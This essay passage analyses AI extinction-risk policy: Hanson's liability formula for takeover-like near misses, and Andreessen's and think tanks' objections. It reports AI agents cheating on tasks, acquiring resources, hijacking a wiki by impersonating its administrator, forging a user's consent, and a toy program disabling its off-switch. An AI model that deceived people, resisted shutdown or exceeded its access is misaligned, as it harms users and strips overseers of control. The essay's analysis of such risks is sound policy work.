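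Hanson expects peace because he thinks law and the fear of retaliation, more than kindness, stop people from robbing and killing one another. Working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their savings, but whoever started this would have to worry about being the next target. That may hold among groups that need one another's cooperation, but it is less reassuring if AIs could agree to attack only humans and trust one another afterwards. Shapira points out that horses stopped sharing in the growth of the human economy once people no longer needed them for transport.

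### Making near misses expensive

Hanson often prefers insurance where others would prefer regulation. For example, he wants people to insure against AI suddenly taking most jobs, with payouts from a worldwide portfolio of the assets AI depends on. For extinction, he wants a policy that does a lot of good if the risk is high and imposes little burden if it is low, so that nobody has to settle the probability first. *Foom Liability* combines three existing legal tools into such a policy.

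He starts with strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. A driver usually has to pay for a car accident only if he or she was careless, but someone who uses dynamite or keeps a pet tiger is strictly liable, because courts find it hard to say how much care is enough. Nobody knows how much care is enough to prevent foom either, so Hanson would apply strict liability to AI too.

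A company might also cause more harm than it could pay for. Hanson would therefore require developers at substantial risk of liability to carry insurance, as proof in advance that they could pay.

That still leaves harms too large for any insurer to cover, and extinction, which would leave no court to impose liability. Hanson proposes punishing smaller accidents that resemble the early stages of a takeover. He thinks that for every disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI trying and failing to hide its plans, or breaking free but not being capable enough to do lasting damage. A company that worked hard to avoid these near misses would also make the disaster less likely.

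The damages are D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
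- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that didn't belong to its owners

Hanson gives no values for M and F. The table uses $10 million and 2, purely as an illustration, and the accidents are invented.

| Accident | Harm | Conditions met | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing software overcharges customers | $50 million | 0 | $60 million |
| A poorly monitored, general-purpose agent deletes a client's records | $50 million | 3 | $480 million |
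| A similar agent also lies, steals and resists shutdown | $50 million | 6 | $3.84 billion |
| The same, but staff stop it almost at once | $1 million | 6 | $704 million |

The last row shows why the formula includes M. If the formula multiplied only the harm, a company that got lucky would owe only $64 million for an escape that might have ended very badly. Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a much broader group than the victims, presumably so that nobody profits greatly from being hurt.

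The damages depend heavily on F. If it were 4 instead of 2, the damages in the third row would be about $246 billion, and few companies could find an insurer. Peter McCluskey, whose reply is also titled *Foom Liability*, at first took the proposal for a near-total ban on human-level AI. On reflection he preferred it to a pause, and suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. His first reaction had some merit, because a developer who can't work without insurance needs an insurer's permission. The scheme therefore gives up some permissionless innovation, even though no official has to approve the work.

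### When there is nobody left to sue

Others have developed the same idea in more legal detail. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that ordinary damages fail even for harms far smaller than extinction. If an AI killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, a worse disaster would cost the company nothing more, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes. Weil's remedy is also punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the harm the victims suffered. *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025) recommends a similar package for the United States, with strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

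Hanson's liability proposal helps only if smaller accidents happen first. He argues that foom is such a specific scenario that many other scenarios must come close to it, which is plausible but far from certain. But the AI he describes succeeds by hiding its intentions. If systems became good at hiding their intentions before they became dangerous, courts might have few near misses to punish.

Near misses would also have to be very common for the penalties to reflect the whole danger. If they were 100 times as likely as extinction, the penalty for each would have to be $6 trillion for a company to bear the full expected loss on Posner's valuation, and no insurer could pay that. If they were 100,000 times as likely, the penalty would be $6 billion. Smaller penalties would still encourage care, but less than the danger warrants.

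Yudkowsky, who expects foom and debated it with Hanson in 2008, gave the plan qualified approval. "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping," he wrote. Worldwide enforcement would be hard to achieve, for the reasons Thierer gives about rival states.

### The near misses of 2026

Some candidates appeared in the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the agents that got loose within OpenAI worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Moody (2026) describes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* how some of them took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They posed as its administrator by registering the same username with one Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

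A court applying Hanson's formula might find four conditions fairly easily in the wiki case, since the software was agentic, could do many tasks, used a site that wasn't its owner's, and arguably had negligent monitors. The illustrative numbers would give damages of $160 million, even with almost no harm to anyone. If the fake username also counted as intentional deception, the total would double. Moody thinks that calling such agents "rogue" treats software too much like a person, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely object to "intentional" for the same reason.

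The wiki case also exposes a weakness in the scheme. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover for months before it became public. Victims can't sue over an incident they haven't heard of. A formula that doubles the damages with each alarming detail also gives a company more reason to keep quiet. Hanson does want extra damages where harms often escape punishment, but courts can award them only if someone discovers the harm. His scheme would probably need the disclosure rules and whistleblower protections that Ball and others have proposed.

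Hanson doesn't appear to have responded to these incidents or changed his estimate since the 2024 debate. He now works on a different threat to civilization, the possibility that cultural evolution has broken down, leaving societies to drift into habits that could end them. He discusses it in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview from late 2025 at the earliest.

The incidents do little to show that one AI could outgrow the whole world, so Hanson has some reason to keep his estimate low. They are stronger evidence against waiting. In 2023 he called it an odd time to worry, because chatbots were so unlike self-improving agents with hidden intentions, and he proposed working harder on control once "concrete serious control problems" appeared. Agents that break into other companies' computers and impersonate an administrator are a concrete problem, and engineers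 can study them in a way that nobody in 1500 could have studied a 20th-century weapon. By his own rule, it seems to be time to work harder on control, even if the chance of extinction is still below 1%.

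## Marc Andreessen and the free-market think tanks: no exception for AI

Hanson designed a liability scheme for people who fear an AI takeover. Marc Andreessen, the investor whose manifesto prompted Buterin's essay, and most writers at the free-market think tanks offer no such scheme. They leave AI extinction risk outside the catastrophe exception, but on two different grounds. Some reject the exception altogether, so that even a possible catastrophe would not justify precaution. Others accept the exception but deny that AI meets it. Evidence that AI was becoming dangerous should worry the second group, but it would make no difference to the first.

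Only Andreessen comes close to rejecting the exception, and he does so in only one of his two best-known essays on the subject.

### Two essays, two positions

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and wrote that "we must jettison it with extreme prejudice". He mentioned no exception for catastrophe. He also put "existential risk" first on a list of names for what he sees as a 60-year campaign to demoralize society, ahead of "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He leaves little room for an exception by counting the whole idea of existential risk among his enemies, but saying that he rejects one takes a small inference, because he never says he would refuse precaution against a threat he believed in.

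Like Hanson, Andreessen thinks excessive caution held back nuclear power. He also says people invented the precautionary principle to hold it back, which is doubtful because the principle has wider origins in environmental and health policy.

Andreessen also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. But counting lives doesn't obviously favor his side. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 15 million more deaths, but it would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, the threshold would be only about 0.75 points. To oppose the delay, Andreessen has to believe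 that it would hardly reduce the danger, and he can't establish that by calling existential risk a bad idea.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped before his list of enemies.

Andreessen had argued more carefully four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published in June 2023 by a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone "a profound category error", because AI isn't the kind of thing that decides to kill. But he doesn't dismiss catastrophic dangers as a class. He accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, wants the authorities to prevent crimes such as making a bioweapon, and considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. The essay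 therefore fits the second position, and readers persuaded by it could change sides without contradicting themselves if AI turned out to pursue goals that nobody had given it.

### Does the danger need a will?

Andreessen argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and won't come to life "any more than your toaster will". He is probably right that AI isn't alive, but that has little to do with the danger. Whether it has goals matters a great deal, and he can't rule them out on the grounds that it isn't alive, because a chess program isn't alive either and it plays to win.

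A program could cause harm without having a will. For example, its owners might score it by the number of tasks it finishes. If it works normally, it will finish 100, but there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off before it finishes any. If it first disables the switch, which takes time, it will finish 98. The expected scores are 90 and 98, so a program that picks the higher one disables the switch, even though it has no fear of being switched off. This happens because its owners forgot to include the switch in the score. A 10-point penalty for touching the switch would reverse the choice, but it is hard to think of every such penalty in advance.

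The example shows only that the danger isn't a category error, not that it is likely. Killing everybody would require far more capability than disabling a switch. Language models also don't consult an explicit score while they work, although developers do train them by rewarding finished tasks.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes Max Tegmark as an example of extreme rhetoric, but the quotation is one of the best short replies to Andreessen. Tegmark thinks that a superintelligence would probably not need to turn evil or conscious to drive humanity extinct. It would do so "because it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Tegmark published this in *Time* more than a month before Andreessen's essay, so Andreessen was refuting a version of the fear that a prominent opponent had already rejected.

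Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst, made a better version of the argument in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his Reason review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Chilson objects that this definition makes every intelligent system an agent that shapes the world. Google Maps, for example, predicts how long a commute will take but can't clear the traffic. He argues that steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting. He says language models only predict, and that in the agents companies build from them, the parts that set goals and make plans rely on traditional techniques that engineers can inspect.

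Chilson is right about the definition, since a system can understand the world without acting on it. But his account of agents was already out of date when the review appeared online in January 2026. Engineers often write little more than a loop that passes the model's output to a browser or command line and returns the result. The trained model makes the plan and chooses each step. Companies have a strong incentive to combine prediction and steering, because customers will pay for software that carries out tasks.

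He also argues that markets, societies and ecosystems would resist a superintelligence, and that no amount of computing power would let it predict them accurately. This is a good argument against an AI that tries to run the world to a plan, but a much weaker one against an AI that merely wrecks it. People have never predicted ecosystems well either, yet they have driven many species extinct, often without meaning to. Chilson adds that markets have made people rich even though nobody fully understands or controls them. That is true, but markets serve people largely because people do the buying and selling.

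Chilson calls AI extinction an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he accepts that cyberattacks and misuse are real risks. He doesn't mention an exception, but his demand for evidence puts him closer to the second position than the first.

Some of Andreessen's opponents accept his framing of the question. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Calling AI a creature lets critics reply that it isn't alive, but a machine can be unpredictable enough to be dangerous without being alive.

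The category-error argument also does not cover misuse. Noah Smith fears that a terrorist could have an AI design a pandemic, and the AI would not need a will of its own to do that. Andreessen answers that making a bioweapon is already illegal and that defenders can use AI too. But the law hardly deters a terrorist who expects to die, so Andreessen's answer depends almost entirely on defenders using AI successfully. Buterin has similar hopes for defensive technology, but he wanted a pause button in case that technology developed too slowly.

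Andreessen's last objection on the merits is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. These are good questions with partial answers. People who fear a takeover predict that capable agents will deceive their users and evade controls at least some of the time, and that prediction could have turned out to be false. In his Reason column *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026), Steven Greenhut cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that counted 1,664 real-world incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI. In one, an AI inserted fake messages from its user into a conversation to simulate consent, then told the user they were genuine.

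Most such incidents fall far short of extinction. But Andreessen also claimed in his a16z essay that people control AI "like any other technology". That claim is testable, and the incidents count against it because they include AI forging its users' permission, which a word processor doesn't do.

### What the think tanks offer as evidence

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They trace the AI technopanic to June 2022, when a Google engineer said the company's language model was sentient. It grew after a *New York Times* columnist described an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and peaked in June 2023 with a *Time* cover about the end of humanity. They also collect alarming quotations and drastic proposals, including a call by Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*,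 for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after a war against computers in the *Dune* novels.

This is decent evidence that the press exaggerates and that some of the proposed remedies are extreme, but we can learn very little from it about how dangerous AI is. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues more or less agree, writing that the label doesn't mean the technology is harmless and that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats". They object to the way people argue. Thierer, one of the three, keeps a catastrophe exception in his own work, so the report isn't evidence that its authors reject the exception itself.

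One of their warning signs is quasi-religious language about apocalypse. But the optimists talk this way too, so tone is a poor guide to who is right. Andreessen's manifesto opens by announcing "good news" and closes with a list of patron saints. In the June essay he compares the AI-risk movement to millenarian cults, whose members expect everything to be transformed. Yet he also describes an economy in which AI repeatedly replaces all human labor as "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

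The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a more technical paper, *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), on what kind of regulation suits generative AI (models such as ChatGPT that produce text or other content). The European Union's AI Act sorts applications by expected risk and requires testing and approval for the riskiest, much as drug regulators do. The paper argues that these methods were designed for an older kind of AI and that regulators would do better to handle applications case by case.

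The key points don't address extinction, so the paper can't be confidently assigned to either position. Its argument works best when the harm comes from an application, such as software that misreads a scan, but is of little use for a model that breaks out of a test environment before it has any application. If generative models are so versatile that regulators can't list their risks in advance, rules for particular uses will miss some of those risks too.

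By contrast, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which campaigns against excessive regulation, explicitly keeps an exception. CEI's *Rules for Robots* says that governments should prioritize existential risks "when the danger is shown to be of sufficient magnitude", and that the remedies may have to be more aggressive than those for ordinary harms. How the exception applies in practice depends on what counts as showing the danger.

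Under CEI's four-step framework, regulators should demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the possible solutions and rank them. The steps come from a 1993 executive order and 2003 guidance on how federal agencies should analyze regulations, so they are based on experience with regulation in general. At the first step, regulators must prove that the problem is substantial and usually that it is systemic, "rather than merely anecdotal". If that means proving that AI will cause extinction, the exception is useless, because precaution is for cases where proof isn't available.

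On a more generous reading, regulators could use smaller failures to show the danger, and 1,664 incidents in a year look more systemic than anecdotal. CEI also advises regulators to fix a leaky roof instead of repeatedly mopping the floor, which for AI would mean changing how companies train and test their models instead of punishing a company after each escape. So a framework written to discourage hasty regulation could support rules for AI development, provided those rules survived the comparison with alternatives in the last two steps.

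Greenhut, a colleague of Thierer's at the R Street Institute, cites the most worrying evidence of anyone in this group and still opposes regulation. A chatbot had unnerved him by flattering him, turning harsh when he asked for honesty, and refusing to correct a mistake about a book even after he mentioned that he had written it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% also troubles him, though he doesn't know how Hubinger calculated it. But he thinks governments that struggle to modernize Department of Motor Vehicles computers can't possibly control systems that "are a mystery even to their creators".

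If even the creators don't understand these systems, that is a reason to worry more and hardly a reason to leave the matter to them. Regulators don't have to understand a model to make its developer report an escape, and requiring that is much easier than building a working computer system. The laws that Greenhut calls futile were meant to protect children and make chatbots disclose what they are, so their failure would be little evidence against rules on loss of control. He never says whether extinction deserves an exception. One can infer that he makes no exception for AI because he thinks the precautions would fail, and whether precautions would work is the fourth of the conditions that recur across the exceptions.

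### Cato and Reason in 2026

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, publishes commentary by Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) treats predictions of doom and of utopia as distractions from duller work, such as retraining workers and deciding how schools should teach writing. If Americans get AI wrong, he writes, it won't be "because we miscalculated the probability of catastrophe". He wants pilot programs, laws that expire unless legislators review them, and politicians who can admit that a policy failed and adjust it.

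This is sensible advice about schools and jobs, where people can try something and change course. But Frazier gives no reason to think that extinction is unlikely, and his claim about how Americans might get AI wrong assumes that it is. Two days later, in *Something Big Is Happening in AI*, Frazier and Chilson (2026) called AI a "huge opportunity" rather than a storm or an epidemic to wait out. It may well be one, but that doesn't rule out danger, and neither article sets out a rule for catastrophes that would show which group its authors belong to.

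The arguments in Reason, a libertarian magazine, shifted during 2026. In January Chilson wrote there that language models had "no ability to act in the world". By September Greenhut was describing agents that lie and forge consent, and his argument against regulation could hold even if the danger was real. The shift shows how the year's events changed what skeptics had to explain, though it doesn't show that either writer changed his mind.

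### Who gains from the fear

Andreessen also argues from the motives of people who support AI regulation. He borrows an idea that economists take from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but, by his account, left the same banks much larger.

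Andreessen extends the charge to people who earn a living by warning about AI, and suspects that some engineers confess to building something terrible because it makes their work sound important. He concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he also tries to answer their arguments.

The accusation returned after Coxon's resignation. In Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), the journalist Robby Soave rejected the theory, promoted by Elon Musk, that the alarm was an organized deception. A day later Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Soave still thought the warnings might be a marketing stunt, since a product that could destroy the world sounds impressive. Coxon had already denied this. He wrote that executives tone down their fears in public and express them in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

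The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon very well, because he gave up his job, but it fits Anthropic somewhat better. Soave points out that the company asked the government to constrain its competitors along with itself, and that critics have accused Meta of supporting social media regulation that would protect its lead.

Soave also wrote that a risk above 10% is significant, and that most people wouldn't want the companies to proceed if it "was really that high". He seems to accept precaution against extinction in principle but doubt the estimate, which is the second position again. He asked how Hubinger arrived at the figure, which is a fair question about a personal estimate. He also asked whether it accounts for the lives that superintelligence might save, which matters for deciding what to do but doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

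Self-interest can weaken a warning, but only up to a point. Suppose someone initially sees a 5% chance that AI is as dangerous as some insiders believe. If insiders would warn of the danger 60% of the time when it was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, hearing a warning should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. If they would warn equally often either way, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 5%. So even complete proof that the warnings are self-serving only returns people to their original estimate, and going below it requires an argument about AI itself.

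If being paid to warn about AI makes someone a likely bootlegger, having large investments in AI should raise similar doubts about someone who calls it safe. In the June essay, Andreessen says that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can, and they would probably lose money if governments slowed AI down. Some free-market think tanks have taken donations from technology companies, so readers can reasonably question their motives too. These financial interests don't show that Andreessen or the think tanks are wrong.

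A financial interest doesn't reliably predict what someone will say, either. Point Nine, another venture capital firm that invests in AI, published *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* as a rejoinder to Andreessen. Its author agrees completely with him about the benefits of AI and is excited to fund startups in the field, but disagrees with the rest of his essay.

Motives are more useful for judging a proposed rule than for judging the danger. If a large AI company asks for regulation, it makes sense to check whether the burden would fall on the company or on its smaller rivals. The cost thresholds in SB 1047, for example, would have spared most startups. A bootlegger would benefit much more from a license that every developer had to buy.
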